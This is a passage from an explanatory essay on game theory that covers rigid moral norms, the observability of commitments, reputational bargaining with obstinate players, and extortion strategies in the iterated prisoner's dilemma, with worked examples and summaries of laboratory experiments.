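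Adding participants can also reverse the result. *Mutualism and evolutionary multiplayer games* (2013) finds that slow evolution can be harmful in larger groups even when it helps in pairs. In *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects in mutualisms*, Gao, Li and Wang (2015) model a group game in which one species evolves eight times more slowly than the other. The faster species gets the larger share at first, but the slower one gets it if cooperation brings a large enough additional reward.

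A similar effect may disadvantage minorities in human societies, according to *The Cultural Red Queen and the Cultural Red King*. If a minority makes up 10% of a population and people meet at random, its members meet someone from the majority in 90% of their encounters, while majority members meet someone from the minority in only 10% of theirs. Each minority member therefore has nine times as many opportunities to learn how to deal with the other group. Even if nobody makes a threat, the minority may learn to accept worse terms before the majority has adjusted at all.

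### Rules that accept no excuses

People also have to decide how to judge those who fail to cooperate. Someone who adapts to circumstances will forgive a person with a good excuse, but this gives others a reason to invent excuses. *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* (Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues, 2026) models this problem.

In the first stage of the model, people decide whether to contribute to a common project. Contributing normally takes less from a person than it gives others, but hardship makes it take more from some people. Observers can see who contributes, but they can't reliably tell whether someone who doesn't has a good reason. They then decide whom to trust. People who are trusted can repay that trust or keep what they've received. Patient people repay it because they want others to trust them later.

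Under a rigid norm, observers trust only people who contributed. Under a flexible norm, they also trust people who seem to have a good excuse for not contributing. Both norms can sustain cooperation, but under different conditions.

Suppose an observer gives up 1 to trust someone and gets back 2 if that person repays the trust. Trusting is then worthwhile if at least half the people trusted will repay. Of 100 people, 50 are patient enough to repay, 20 are opportunists who contribute only if they can't use a false excuse, and 30 never contribute. Each person has a 20% chance of hardship, and false excuses work 40% of the time.

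Under the flexible norm, an average of 20 people have a real excuse and another 16 successfully fake one. Only 10 of these 36 would repay trust, so observers shouldn't trust people with excuses, and the norm collapses. Under the rigid norm, the opportunists contribute whenever they don't face hardship. If the 10 most patient people contribute even under hardship, an average of 58 people contribute, and 42 of them would repay trust, so observers do well to trust contributors.

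The rigid norm has two drawbacks in this example. On average, 8 people who would have repaid trust lose it because they faced hardship and didn't contribute. Another 2 contribute despite hardship, although this hurts them more than it helps everyone else. Lie-Panis and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between efficiency and robustness. Flexible rules give better results when people can safely trust each other. Rigid rules can sustain cooperation when excuses are too easy to fake or too many people are impatient, although even the rigid norm fails if people are impatient enough.

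Rigidity can also fail when people are trustworthy enough. If most people are patient and false excuses rarely work, someone who missed a contribution probably had a good reason and would repay trust. An observer then does better by trusting that person than by following the rigid norm and withholding trust, so only the flexible norm can last.

Lie-Panis and colleagues predict that people will apply rules more flexibly to family and friends than to strangers, and will make more allowance for hardships that are easy to verify. They note that women in late pregnancy often receive accommodations, such as seats on public transport, that are much rarer in early pregnancy, when their needs may be similar but are harder to see. Their model covers which norms can sustain themselves, but not how a society would move from one to another.

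## Does rigidity help if the other side cannot see it?

In the pay-4-or-lose-6 game, the threatener leaves rigid refusers alone because she can see that they won't pay. Suppose instead that she can't tell targets apart and knows only that a share *p* of them are refusers. She gains 4 by threatening an adaptive target and loses 1 by threatening a refuser, so her average gain from a threat is 4 − 5*p*. She threatens everyone if *p* is below 0.8 and nobody if it is above.

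| Share of refusers | Refuser gets | Adaptive target gets |
|---|---|---|
| Below 80% | 4 | 6 |
| Above 80% | 10 | 10 |

A hidden refuser never does better than an adaptive target. When refusers are too few to stop the threats, each loses 6 while an adaptive target loses 4. When there are enough of them, they stop the threats for everyone, including the targets who would have paid. Ellingsen's fair players likewise protect the adaptive players around them.

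When the share of refusers is below 80%, they earn less than adaptive targets and become rarer. Above 80%, the two types earn the same, so selection doesn't maintain the share of refusers. If threateners sometimes make a threat by mistake, refusers earn slightly less even above 80%, and their share slowly falls until threats are worthwhile again. Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya proved more generally in 2001 that if nobody can observe anyone else's preferences, evolution can only settle on behaviour that is a Nash equilibrium for players who care about their true payoffs. A hidden preference for refusing can't change how others treat the person who has it, so it survives only if the actions it leads to are worthwhile in themselves.

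Schelling's bargainers send agents with fixed instructions, but these instructions also don't help if the other side doesn't know about them.

### A signal that is sometimes wrong

Most real cases lie between full visibility and none. Suppose the threatener has a signal of each target's type, perhaps from his manner or from gossip, that is right with probability *q*. If she threatens only the targets who look adaptive, a refuser gets 10 when she reads him correctly and 4 when she doesn't, which averages 4 + 6*q*. An adaptive target gets 6 when she reads him correctly and 10 when she doesn't, which averages 10 − 4*q*. If the signal is right 90% of the time, refusers average 9.4 and adaptive targets 6.4.

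However, she will not always follow the signal. If half the targets are refusers, someone who looks like a refuser is one with probability *q*, and she leaves him alone only if *q* is above 80%. If the signal is right 75% of the time, she does better to threaten everyone, and refusers then get 4, as they would if she had no signal.

The rarer refusers are, the more accurate the signal has to be, because a larger share of the targets who look like refusers are adaptive ones she has misread. If refusers make up 10% of targets, the signal must be right more than 97.3% of the time before she spares anyone. If they make up 1%, it must be right more than 99.7% of the time.

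This makes it hard for visible rigidity to spread while it is rare. If the signal is right 90% of the time, the threatener ignores it until refusers exceed four in thirteen targets, or about 31%. Below that share, refusers earn 4 while adaptive targets earn 6, so refusers die out. Above it, refusers earn 9.4 while adaptive targets earn 6.4, so refusers spread until they make up about 97% of targets. At that point, the threatener stops threatening even targets who look adaptive.

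### What if adaptive players can fake it?

Adaptive targets also have a reason to make the signal less reliable. Suppose half the targets are refusers with a recognisable appearance, which an adaptive target can copy at a cost of 1. If only a few do so, each avoids paying 4. If fakes make up more than one in five of the apparent refusers, the threatener does better to threaten them all, and the disguise no longer protects anyone.

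In equilibrium, exactly one in five apparent refusers is an adaptive target in disguise. The threatener is then indifferent between threatening apparent refusers and leaving them alone, and she threatens them 75% of the time. A disguised target gets 6 on average after paying for the disguise, the same as an adaptive target without one. A real refuser gets only 5.5. The disguise therefore removes most of the refusers' protection without making adaptive targets any better off.

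If faking a refusal to give in lowers an adaptive target's payoff by 2, the threatener threatens apparent refusers only half the time, and real refusers get 7. Real refusers do better than adaptive targets as long as faking lowers the payoff by more than about 1.33. Schelling remarked that a sophisticated negotiator may find it hard to seem obstinate. That difficulty therefore benefits people who really are obstinate.

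### Commitments seen through noise

A target may also be able to choose whether to be rigid. Suppose he can commit to refusing, but doing so lowers his payoff by 0.5. If the threatener always sees whether he has committed, he commits, she does not threaten him, and he gets 9.5. Now suppose she misreads him 1% of the time.

If she is certain that he has bound himself, she will treat any sign to the contrary as a misreading and leave him alone. But then he could gain 0.5 by not binding himself, so she would be wrong. If she is certain that he hasn't bound himself, she threatens him whatever she sees. Binding himself would then leave him with 3.5 instead of 6, so he doesn't, and she is right. He therefore gets 6 in the only equilibrium in which neither of them randomises, the same as if she could not see his commitment.

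Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, first made this argument about leaders and followers. Economists had usually assumed both that one player moves first and that the other sees the move perfectly. Bagwell separated the two assumptions and found that the advantage of moving first disappears if there is even slight noise in what the follower sees.

Van Damme and Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that this conclusion depends on ruling out random choices. They showed that Bagwell's game always has another equilibrium, in which players randomise, and that its outcome is close to the leader's usual one when the noise is small. The threat game also has an equilibrium of this kind. The target binds himself 99.7% of the time. The threatener leaves him alone if he looks bound and threatens him about 13% of the time if he doesn't. These threats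 are just frequent enough to make binding himself worth the 0.5, and the target ends up with 9.49, almost as much as with perfect observation.

In a third equilibrium, he rarely binds himself and gets about 6. So a little noise doesn't have to destroy the value of a commitment, but it makes that value depend on which equilibrium the players expect. Van Damme and Hurkens use a theory of how players choose between equilibria to argue for the one close to the leader's outcome in Bagwell's game. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, conclude that for any number of players, apart from exceptional cases, at least one outcome of the game without noise is close to an equilibrium outcome when the noise is small.

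A cost of observing can undermine the value of commitment, just as noise can. If the threatener has to pay to find out whether the target has bound himself, she won't pay when she is already sure of the answer, and he has no reason to bind himself if she won't look. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, a small cost of observing the leader's action makes equilibrium payoffs the same as if the action were invisible. Commitment regains its value when players are less than fully rational and sometimes make mistakes. Its value also depends on how observation works. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, lets the follower in a contest pay for a more or less precise signal and finds an equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment.

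Huck and Müller (1998) tested Bagwell's argument in the laboratory in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*. Participants played versions of a game like his that differed in how reliably the second mover learned what the first had done. Once participants had some experience, their behaviour did not support Bagwell's prediction, but it gave some support to the equilibrium that van Damme and Hurkens favoured. People seem to respond to a fairly reliable signal of commitment, even though a player who was perfectly confident in her reasoning could conclude that she should ignore it.

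### Bargaining with someone who may be obstinate

In the threat game, the target gets one chance to pay or refuse. Negotiators usually have longer, and each can learn from the other's failure to give in. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) models two players who divide a surplus and can keep making offers, though both would rather agree sooner. Each player has a small chance of being obstinate, which means always demanding the same share, accepting any offer of at least that much and rejecting anything less. Otherwise, the player is adaptive. Each player knows only their own type.

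The first consequence is that adaptive players imitate obstinate ones. If they always behaved differently, anyone who made the obstinate demand would seem obstinate, and an adaptive opponent would give in. An adaptive player could then get the obstinate player's share just by asking for it. Because adaptive players therefore make the same demand, it doesn't prove that a player is obstinate.

The second consequence is that a player who reveals she is adaptive has more or less lost. Myerson showed in 1991 that when one player is certainly adaptive and the other may be obstinate, the adaptive one gives in almost at once if offers are frequent. Fanning and Wolitzky (2020), in *Reputational Bargaining*, explain why. The player known to be adaptive would hold out only if she expected her opponent to soften soon. Each time he doesn't, she becomes more confident that he is obstinate, and waiting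 longer makes sense only if she expects him to soften even sooner. The chances of softening that she has to expect soon add up to the whole probability that he is adaptive, and she then has no reason to keep waiting.

Changing one's demand is therefore nearly the same as accepting the other side's. Each player effectively decides only how long to wait before giving in. Economists call this a war of attrition.

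### A worked case

Suppose the players are dividing 10. The first demands 6 and the second demands 7, and each has a 1% chance of being obstinate. Both lose value at a rate of 10% a day while they wait.

The first player could accept 3 now, so he loses 0.3 for each day he waits. He gets 6, or 3 more, if the second player gives in, so he is indifferent between waiting and accepting when she gives in at a rate of 10% a day. She could accept 4 now, so she loses 0.4 for each day she waits, and she also gains 3 if he gives in. To keep her indifferent, he has to give in at a rate of about 13.3% a day.

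These rates follow from the need to keep each player indifferent between waiting and conceding. A player would never concede if the other were giving in faster, and would concede immediately if the other were giving in more slowly.

Only adaptive players give in, so every day without a concession makes each player look more obstinate. At these rates, the first player's chance of being obstinate would rise from 1% to 100% in about 35 days, and the second player's in about 46. But both chances have to reach 100% on the same day. If the second player became sure on day 35 that the first player was obstinate, she would give in immediately. He would expect this and stop conceding shortly before then, which contradicts the assumption that he concedes at a steady rate.

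The second player therefore has to make up the difference at the start, by giving in at once with a probability of 68%. If she doesn't give in, her opponent raises his estimate of the probability that she is obstinate from 1% to 3.2%, which is just enough for both players to become certain on day 35 that the other is obstinate.

The first player gets 6 with a probability of 68%. Otherwise he enters a war of attrition worth 3 to him, because he is always willing to accept 3 straight away, so his average is 5.05. The second player gets 4 on average, although she asked for more. She loses the race because her demand leaves her opponent so little that he loses little by waiting. She can therefore concede slowly and still keep him in the game, but this means that her reputation for obstinacy also grows slowly.

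Abreu and Gul find that, in general, a player's position is stronger the more patient he is, the more likely he seems at the outset to be obstinate, and the less he demands. The effect of demanding less differs from the earlier games with commitments, in which a more aggressive demand was often better.

Making obstinacy rarer does not make it less important:

| Chance that each player is obstinate | Chance that the second player gives in at once | First player's average | Second player's average |
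|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44% | 4.31 | 4 |
| 1% | 68% | 5.05 | 4 |
| 0.01% | 90% | 5.70 | 4 |

The averages are for adaptive players. When obstinacy is rare, reputations take longer to build, so the faster growth of the first player's reputation has more time to compound, and the second player needs a bigger head start to offset it. Less of the 10 is also wasted, because the second player usually gives in before the waiting begins.

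### Is it better to be obstinate or to be able to pretend?

If both players demand 6 and nothing else changes, neither has an advantage in the race, so neither gives in at the start. Each concedes at 20% a day, and the war lasts up to 23 days. An adaptive player gets 4 on average, 1 less than from an immediate even split. An obstinate player gets 3.996. On the last day, an adaptive player would conclude that his opponent was never going to move and accept the 4. The obstinate player refuses it and so earns less, though delay has by then greatly reduced its value.

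An adaptive player in this model can do anything an obstinate one can, and can also stop, so a truly obstinate player never does better, as in the threat game with hidden types. But a player does benefit when the other side suspects he is obstinate. In the worked case, the first player would have got about 3 if he had been known for certain to be adaptive. A 1% chance that he was obstinate raised this to 5.05, even though he was only pretending.

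If both sides can gain this advantage by pretending, their pretences can largely cancel out. When the two sides are in the same position, each would be better off if neither could pretend and they simply split the money.

### Which demand should an adaptive player copy?

Abreu and Gul also allow many kinds of obstinate player, each with a different demand, so an adaptive player has to choose which kind to imitate. The more often adaptive players demand 7, the less likely it is that someone who demands 7 is obstinate, so some adaptive players make other demands instead. Abreu and Gul prove that these two effects together determine a single distribution of outcomes.

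If obstinate players are very rare and there are enough kinds of them, the shares depend only on patience. Two equally patient players get half each. If delay reduces the value of a deal by 5% a day for one player and 10% for the other, the more patient one gets two thirds. Ariel Rubinstein derived the same shares in 1982 for players who take turns making offers and are known not to be obstinate. His result depends on how quickly each player can reply to the other, but Abreu and Gul's doesn't as long as both can make offers often, because a player gains nothing from a new offer that reveals they are adaptive.

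This depends on obstinate players being as inflexible as they seem. Abreu and Gul mention a player who demands a share but would secretly settle for 80% of it. An opponent may then want to offer the 80%, and an adaptive player who has been copying the demand may want to reject that offer and bargain openly. Wolitzky raised a related problem in 2011. Suppose some players announce a fixed demand and hold to it for a long time, but eventually accept anything. If these bluffers outnumber the truly committed players, the other side has a reason to wait them out.

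In 1999, Kambe changed the model so that neither player starts out obstinate. Each player makes a demand and then becomes stuck to it with some known probability, as in Crawford's model of uncertain commitment. Fanning and Wolitzky explain that the players choose demands that add up to exactly the whole and would lead to a tie in the race, so they agree at once. A player who is more likely to get stuck gets a larger share. If two equally patient players divide 10, with a 10% chance that the first gets stuck and a 1% chance that the second does, the first gets about 6.7.

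All these results assume that each player correctly predicts how the other will behave. In *Reputational Bargaining with Minimal Knowledge of Rationality* (2012), Wolitzky calculated how much a player can guarantee himself against an adaptive opponent whose choices are rational given her beliefs, even if those beliefs are wrong. A player with a one in ten chance of being committed to his announced demands can guarantee himself 30% of the surplus, and one with a one in a thousand chance can still guarantee 13%. To do this, he has to demand that share at the start and then raise his demand just enough to make up for any delay. If he raised it more slowly, a late agreement would leave him with less than the guarantee, and if he raised it faster, he would be demanding the whole surplus before his opponent was convinced that he was committed.

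### When the other side can leave

An adaptive player gives in to a possibly obstinate one because her only alternative is to keep waiting. Compte and Jehiel showed in 2002 that this can change if she can walk away. Suppose obstinate players demand 7 out of 10, and either player can leave at any time and get 3.3. An adaptive player who becomes convinced that her opponent is obstinate will leave rather than accept 3. Adaptive players therefore gain nothing by pretending to be obstinate, so they show that they are adaptive and agree at once, just as they would if obstinate players did not exist.

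The option to leave protects adaptive players even if they never use it against each other. But it does so only if leaving is worth more to them than what an obstinate player would give them. Fanning and Wolitzky point out that if there are many kinds of obstinate player, adaptive players will copy moderate demands, which may not be worth leaving over. The option therefore protects adaptive players most when all the obstinate players are greedy.

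Being able to leave can also prolong a stalemate. Atakan and Ekmekci (2013) studied a market in which workers and firms can look for someone else if they fail to agree. When searching is almost effortless, neither side concedes at the start. If one side did, the other could expect to find a generous partner elsewhere and would no longer accept poor terms in its current negotiation. If both sides demand 6 out of 10, adaptive players get 4 each and waste the other 2, however rare obstinate players are.

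Fanning (2016) added a deadline that arrives at an uncertain time. If obstinate players always stick to one demand, many pairs agree at the start, few agree in the middle, many more agree as the deadline approaches, and some never agree. In a later model, he supposed that an event such as an election would change how much delay hurt each side. Both sides may then make incompatible demands and wait, each hoping the event will put the other under pressure. Proposing a compromise doesn't help, because it makes waiting more attractive to the other side.

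A mediator can reduce the delay in some cases. Fanning considers a mediator who privately asks each side whether it would accept a deal, and suggests the deal publicly only if both say yes. He finds that this can work, but only if the mediator sometimes stays silent even when both have said yes.

### Why are there any obstinate players?

If adaptive players do at least as well as obstinate ones, it isn't obvious why any obstinate ones would be left to imitate. Abreu and Sethi (2003) give an evolutionary answer. In their model, being more sophisticated slightly lowers adaptive players' payoffs, and however small this reduction is, some obstinate players survive in every stable population.

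The surviving demands come in pairs that add up to 10, so if some players insist on 7, others must insist on 3. The players who insist on 3 make deals with those who insist on 7. They also keep out newcomers who demand 8, because 8 and 3 add up to more than 10. Dawid and Dermietzel's simulations passed through a similar mixture of demands for 7 and 3, though their adaptive agents could see whom they were facing.

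Basak (2019) suggests that some players who seem obstinate have a high minimum. In his model, each player has a private limit and never accepts less, because that would leave him worse off than no deal. Players with lower limits copy the "obstinate" player for a while and then give in, as in Abreu and Gul's model. Every player in Basak's model is rational, and the "obstinate" player would be making a mistake if he adapted.

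### Bargaining against robots

Researchers can't easily tell whether a stubborn negotiator is obstinate or pretending, but in the laboratory they can supply the obstinate players themselves. In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Embrey, Frechette and Lehrer (2015) had pairs of participants state their demands at the same time. If the demands were incompatible, each participant could stick to their own or give in. In some sessions, the opponent might be a computer that never changed its demand, and participants couldn't tell whether they were facing a computer or a person.

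In those sessions, participants made the computer's demand more often than in sessions where all the opponents were human. They evidently understood the advantage of being mistaken for the computer. But many still asked for half, and agreements took longer than the theory predicts. Embrey and colleagues also found signs of the matching pairs that Abreu and Sethi describe, and they interpreted some participants' claims of only a third as a wish to avoid conflict.

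Heggedal, Helland and Knutsen (2022), in *The Power of Outside Options in the Presence of Obstinate Types*, added the option to leave. Their 392 participants, recruited at universities in Oslo and Copenhagen, took turns making offers over a sum that shrank by 10% each round. Some sessions included robots that always demanded 70%, and a participant in those sessions had a one in four chance of facing one. In some sessions, either player could end the bargaining, and both then got a third of the remaining sum, slightly more than the 30% that the robots offered.

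When robots were present, 45% of participants' opening demands were for exactly 70% without the option, compared with 13% with it. The option also reduced the average delay between two human players from 1.6 rounds to 0.3. Compte and Jehiel's argument predicts both changes.

Without robots, the option to leave made no difference to opening demands, and about one in ten was for more than two thirds of the sum in either case. Some participants kept making such demands in later games even though their opponents almost always walked out, so Heggedal and colleagues concluded that between 10% and 13% of the participants were obstinate themselves. The others did not imitate them. The researchers think imitation requires a shared idea of what an obstinate player would demand, and that the few obstinate students, unlike the robots, did not provide one.

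They ran further sessions to test this explanation, all without the option to leave. When they restricted everyone to demanding either 50% or 70%, the share demanding 70% rose by 15 percentage points in sessions without robots, but the increase was significant in only one of their two statistical tests. In other sessions, they told players after each game whether their opponent had been a robot. This should have discouraged anyone using the robots to hide an embarrassing bluff, but the share of demands for 70% changed by less than one percentage point.

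The option to leave did not save money overall, because players agreed sooner but also walked out too often, and these effects roughly cancelled out. With robots and the option present, human pairs lost 11% of the sum on average, but only 2% in games that ended with an accepted offer. Many participants left even though they had been offered more than the third they would get by leaving. The average demand that made people walk out immediately was 65% in sessions with robots and 61% in sessions without them.

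Someone who turns down 39% to take 33% is not adaptive in the narrow sense of maximising her own money. Heggedal and colleagues suggest that such players leave because they dislike getting less than the other side, and leaving gives both the same amount. They suggest that some may also want to punish greed. These motives can protect a person from greedy offers, but only if proposers expect them. In this experiment, many proposers either didn't expect them or didn't care.

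Earlier experiments also suggest that people are most likely to hold to demands they consider fair. In 1979, Roth and Malouf had pairs bargain over each player's chance of winning a prize. When the two prizes were worth the same, pairs always divided the chances equally. When one player's prize was worth three times as much, agreements clustered around two divisions. One gave both players an equal chance, and the other gave the player with the smaller prize a 75% chance, so both had the same expected winnings. Most agreements came shortly before the deadline, and some pairs never agreed.

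Where there is only one obvious fair division, repeated offers seem to favour it. In an experiment by Fanning and Kloosterman (2019), one player made all the offers and could keep making them indefinitely. Pairs came close to agreeing immediately on an equal split, whereas proposers in a one-shot ultimatum game usually keep more. A proposer who can return with a better offer can't credibly claim that her first offer is final, so a responder who may be holding out for half is in a strong position.

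How willing people are to imitate obstinacy also depends on who they are and what they know about each other. In *Gender differences in bargaining with asymmetric information*, Malik, Mihm and colleagues used Abreu and Gul's set-up, with the experimenters supplying the obstinate opponents. Men copied these opponents more often than women did when players didn't know each other's gender, but the difference disappeared when they knew. Pairs of men also took longer to agree than other pairs.

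## Can players that learn from experience be extorted?

The adaptive players discussed so far mostly worked out their best action from what they knew or believed about the other side. A player can also adapt by trial and error over many rounds, keeping what has worked and dropping what hasn't. This kind of learner doesn't need a theory about his opponent, but without one he may be easy to exploit. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an opponent who follows the right fixed rule can lead him step by step into full cooperation while she keeps most of the gains.

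### A rule that fixes the ratio

Press and Dyson (2012) discovered these rules in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*. They use the same payoffs as before: each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A player's surplus is whatever he gets above 1, the payoff from mutual defection. The extortioner picks a multiple, say 3, and follows a rule that makes her average surplus three times her opponent's, whatever he does.

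Her rule depends only on what happened in the last round:

| Last round | Chance that she cooperates next | Change in her cooperation | Her surplus minus 3 times his |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 22/26 | −4/26 | 2 − 6 = −4 |
| Only she cooperated | 13/26 | −13/26 | −1 − 12 = −13 |
| Only he cooperated | 7/26 | +7/26 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

In the third column, cooperating is 1 and defecting is 0. For example, after a round in which both cooperated, her cooperation falls from 1 to an expected 22/26. In every row, this change is 1/26 of the number in the last column.

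Over a long match, the changes must average almost zero, because her probability of cooperating stays between 0 and 1. The last column must therefore average zero as well, so her average surplus is three times his. This holds however he chooses his moves. Press and Dyson show that he can't escape the ratio by remembering more of the past than she does or by changing his strategy quickly.

He does control how large the two surpluses are. If he cooperates at random with a fixed probability, the average payoffs per round are:

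| How often he cooperates | She gets | He gets |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Half the time | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Always | 3.73 | 1.91 |

A learner who keeps any small change that raises his own payoff will therefore move towards full cooperation. Press and Dyson simulated such learners against an extortioner with a multiple of 5. All of them ended up cooperating fully and got 1.59 per round, while she got 3.94. Press and Dyson did not prove that this always happens, but they found no exception with these payoffs.

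The extortioner can't set her own payoff, which falls to 1 if her opponent always defects. She also has a reason not to demand too large a multiple. As the multiple grows, her best possible payoff approaches 4.33, but his approaches 1, so he has less and less reason to cooperate. With a multiple of 1, the same method can produce tit for tat.

She can also use the method to fix his payoff directly. For example, she can cooperate two thirds of the time after he cooperates. After he defects, she cooperates a third of the time if she also defected, and never if she cooperated. He then averages 2 per round whatever he does. This rule gives him no reason to cooperate, but Press and Dyson point out that she could switch slowly between such rules, raising his payoff when he behaves as she wants.

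### What if he knows that she can change her rule?

The learner in these simulations treats the extortioner's rule as fixed. If he realises that she chose it and could change it, he can refuse to cooperate until she does. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game. Refusing loses him 0.91 per round and loses her 2.73, so she has a strong reason to offer better terms if she is paying attention. If she has set her rule and "gone to lunch", as they put it, he loses by resisting. She is then like Schelling's bargainer who sends an agent with fixed instructions.

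Extortion also fails against another extortioner. Neither cooperates after both have defected, so once that happens they stay there and get 1 each. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2019), in *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, ran a tournament of 204 strategies that shows how costly this can be:

| Strategy | Rank by score | Average score per round | Matches won |
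|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scorer | 1 | 2.94 | 23% |
| Tit for tat | 69 | 2.64 | 0% |
| Extortion with a multiple of 3 | 202 | 1.81 | 86% |
| Always defects | 203 | 1.81 | 93% |

The extortioner beat most of its opponents but spent 69% of its rounds in mutual defection. The highest-scoring strategies extorted weak opponents and cooperated with strong ones. A player that applies the same multiple to every opponent can't do this. These strategies were trained only to score highly.

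### People against extortion programs

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) tested whether people give in to extortion as a learner should. They had 60 students each play 60 rounds against a computer program, without telling them whether their opponent was human. Half the students faced an extortionate program with a multiple of 3 or 1.5. The others faced a generous program, which took the larger loss when the players earned less than they would have from full cooperation.

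Against all four programs, a student would have earned the most by cooperating in every round. But students cooperated only 34% of the time with the extortionate programs, compared with 68% with the generous ones. The extortionate programs earned more than their human opponents, but less than the generous programs did:

| Program | Program's average earnings per round |
|---|---|
| Extortion, multiple of 3 | €0.192 |
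| Extortion, multiple of 1.5 | €0.208 |
| Mild generosity | €0.235 |
| Strong generosity | €0.237 |

Students who faced generous programs also learned to cooperate more, and their cooperation rate rose from 53% in the first ten rounds to 76% in the last ten. Among students who faced extortionate programs, the rate rose only from 30% to 40%, which may have been due to chance, and a third of them never cooperated in the last ten rounds.

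Against the stronger extortioner, a student who cooperated 10 percentage points less often lost about €0.011 per round and cost the program €0.029. Hilbe and colleagues interpret the reduced cooperation as punishment, and more than half of the participants said they cared about equality. But simple reciprocity may explain part of the difference in cooperation. Students cooperated 81% of the time after the program had cooperated and 22% after it had defected, and the extortionate programs always opened by defecting.

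Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) repeated the experiment with 256 students in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, using the stronger extortionate and generous programs. They suspected that the earlier students had too little time to learn and might have behaved differently if they had known they were playing a machine. The new students therefore played either 60 or 500 rounds, and only some of them knew that the opponent was a program.

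Extortion did better than generosity only when students played 500 rounds and knew that they were facing a program. In those games, the extortionate program averaged 2.94 per round and the generous one 2.26. Students facing extortion cooperated 56% of the time in the first hundred rounds and 76% in the last hundred. In the last 60 rounds, the extortionate program averaged 3.13, which is more than it could have earned from constant mutual cooperation. When students knew they were facing a program but played only 60 rounds, the two strategies earned about the same. When students didn't know what they were facing, the generous program earned more than the extortionate one, and its lead was larger in the longer games.

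Comparing extortion with generosity makes it look more effective than it was. In the long games with a known program, students cooperated about equally often with the extortionate program (68% of the time) and the generous one (65%). The generous program earned less largely because it takes most of the loss when its opponent defects. Over the 500 rounds, extortion averaged slightly less than the 3 per round that two steady cooperators would get.

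These results are consistent with Press and Dyson's distinction. A student who thinks the opponent may be a person can hope to change its behaviour by refusing, but has less reason to hope so if the opponent is a program. People may also care less about being treated fairly by a machine. Wang and colleagues leave open whether people would give in to a human they knew was following a fixed rule.

### People as extortioners

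People also try to extort each other. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) found that they succeeded only in games where extortion could be part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, attempts at extortion made cooperation break down.

Unequal power helps the extortioner. In one treatment of *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, one member of each group could replace a partner. Of the 29 people with this power, 13 behaved like extortioners. They averaged 27.1 cents, against 22.1 for the other 16, while their partners' average fell from 22.1 to 16.1. The extortioners were not randomly chosen, so they may have differed from the others in other ways. But their partners had a good reason to keep cooperating, because they could lose their places.

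Refusing to cooperate doesn't always make a human extortioner give way. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* describes an experiment in which competitive players could earn a €10 bonus. Their partners often responded to extortion by defecting, but the extortioners were no more cooperative by the end. Not counting the bonus, the extortioners earned less than generous players did in a version of the game that had no bonus. Punishing an extortioner is therefore less effective if somebody else rewards her for winning.

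Voters can provide such a reward. *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* found that people tend to elect representatives who get other groups to contribute to a shared goal while contributing less themselves.

### Fixed rules that make extortion unprofitable

A player who always defects denies an extortioner any surplus, but he gives her no reason to be fairer, because she gets 1 whatever multiple she uses. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, looked for fixed rules that do give her a reason. They call a strategy unbending if an extortioner's payoff falls as her multiple rises. They also require that the result doesn't depend on how sharply she adjusts her behaviour, which she could change by replacing the 26 in the rule above with another number.

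Hilbe and colleagues' strongly generous program is one of these strategies. It always cooperates after the other player has cooperated. After the other player has defected, it cooperates 18% of the time if it had cooperated itself and 36% of the time if it hadn't. This keeps its average shortfall from 3 three times as large as the other player's. When an extortioner meets a player who uses this rule, the ratios that the two of them enforce together determine both payoffs:

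| Extortioner's multiple | Extortioner gets | Unbending player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 1.5 | 2.71 | 2.14 |
| 3 | 2.50 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 2.38 | 1.14 |

The extortioner still gets more than the unbending player, but a higher multiple gives her a larger share of a smaller total. If she learns from her own payoffs, she will lower the multiple towards 1, until both players get almost 3.

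An unbending player takes a risk, because the extortioner may not be learning. If she sticks to a multiple of 3, he gets 1.50 per round instead of the 1.91 he would get by cooperating fully, so he should give in if he knows she'll never change. If she switches to a fair rule, he gets 3 per round from then on. Refusing therefore gets him a higher total than cooperating fully if she switches before about 73% of the match is over.

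Many strategies are unbending, including some that nobody designed to be unbending. One of these came fourth in Knight and colleagues' tournament. Other strategies, such as "win-stay, lose-shift", are unbending only with certain payoffs. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move if that move brought a good payoff and changes it otherwise.

Suppose that mutual cooperation pays 1 each, mutual defection pays 0, and when only one player defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator loses 3. One-sided defection then gives the two players a combined payoff of −1, which is worse than mutual defection. An extortioner whose rule makes her surplus over mutual defection twice her opponent's loses 0.45 per round against a win-stay, lose-shift player, who loses 0.23. Her rule still holds, but both surpluses are negative, so she loses about twice as much as he does.

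A fixed rule can guide learners other than extortioners, although a learner who changes his behaviour in small steps may get stuck. Chen and Fu give an example in *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics* (2023). In their game, cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 4. The learner never cooperates after a defection, and adjusts only how often he cooperates after a cooperation. Against one unbending rule, he earns the most, 3 per round, by always cooperating after a cooperation. But if he starts out doing so less than one time in seven, each small change that raises his payoff moves him towards never cooperating, where he earns 2.22. Some other unbending rules lead such a learner to cooperate wherever he starts.

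If the unbending player is also learning, he may gradually give up his resistance, as some people do in experiments. Chen and Fu find that he can bring about fairness even if he learns quickly, as long as he remains somewhat unbending.

### Learning with a different goal

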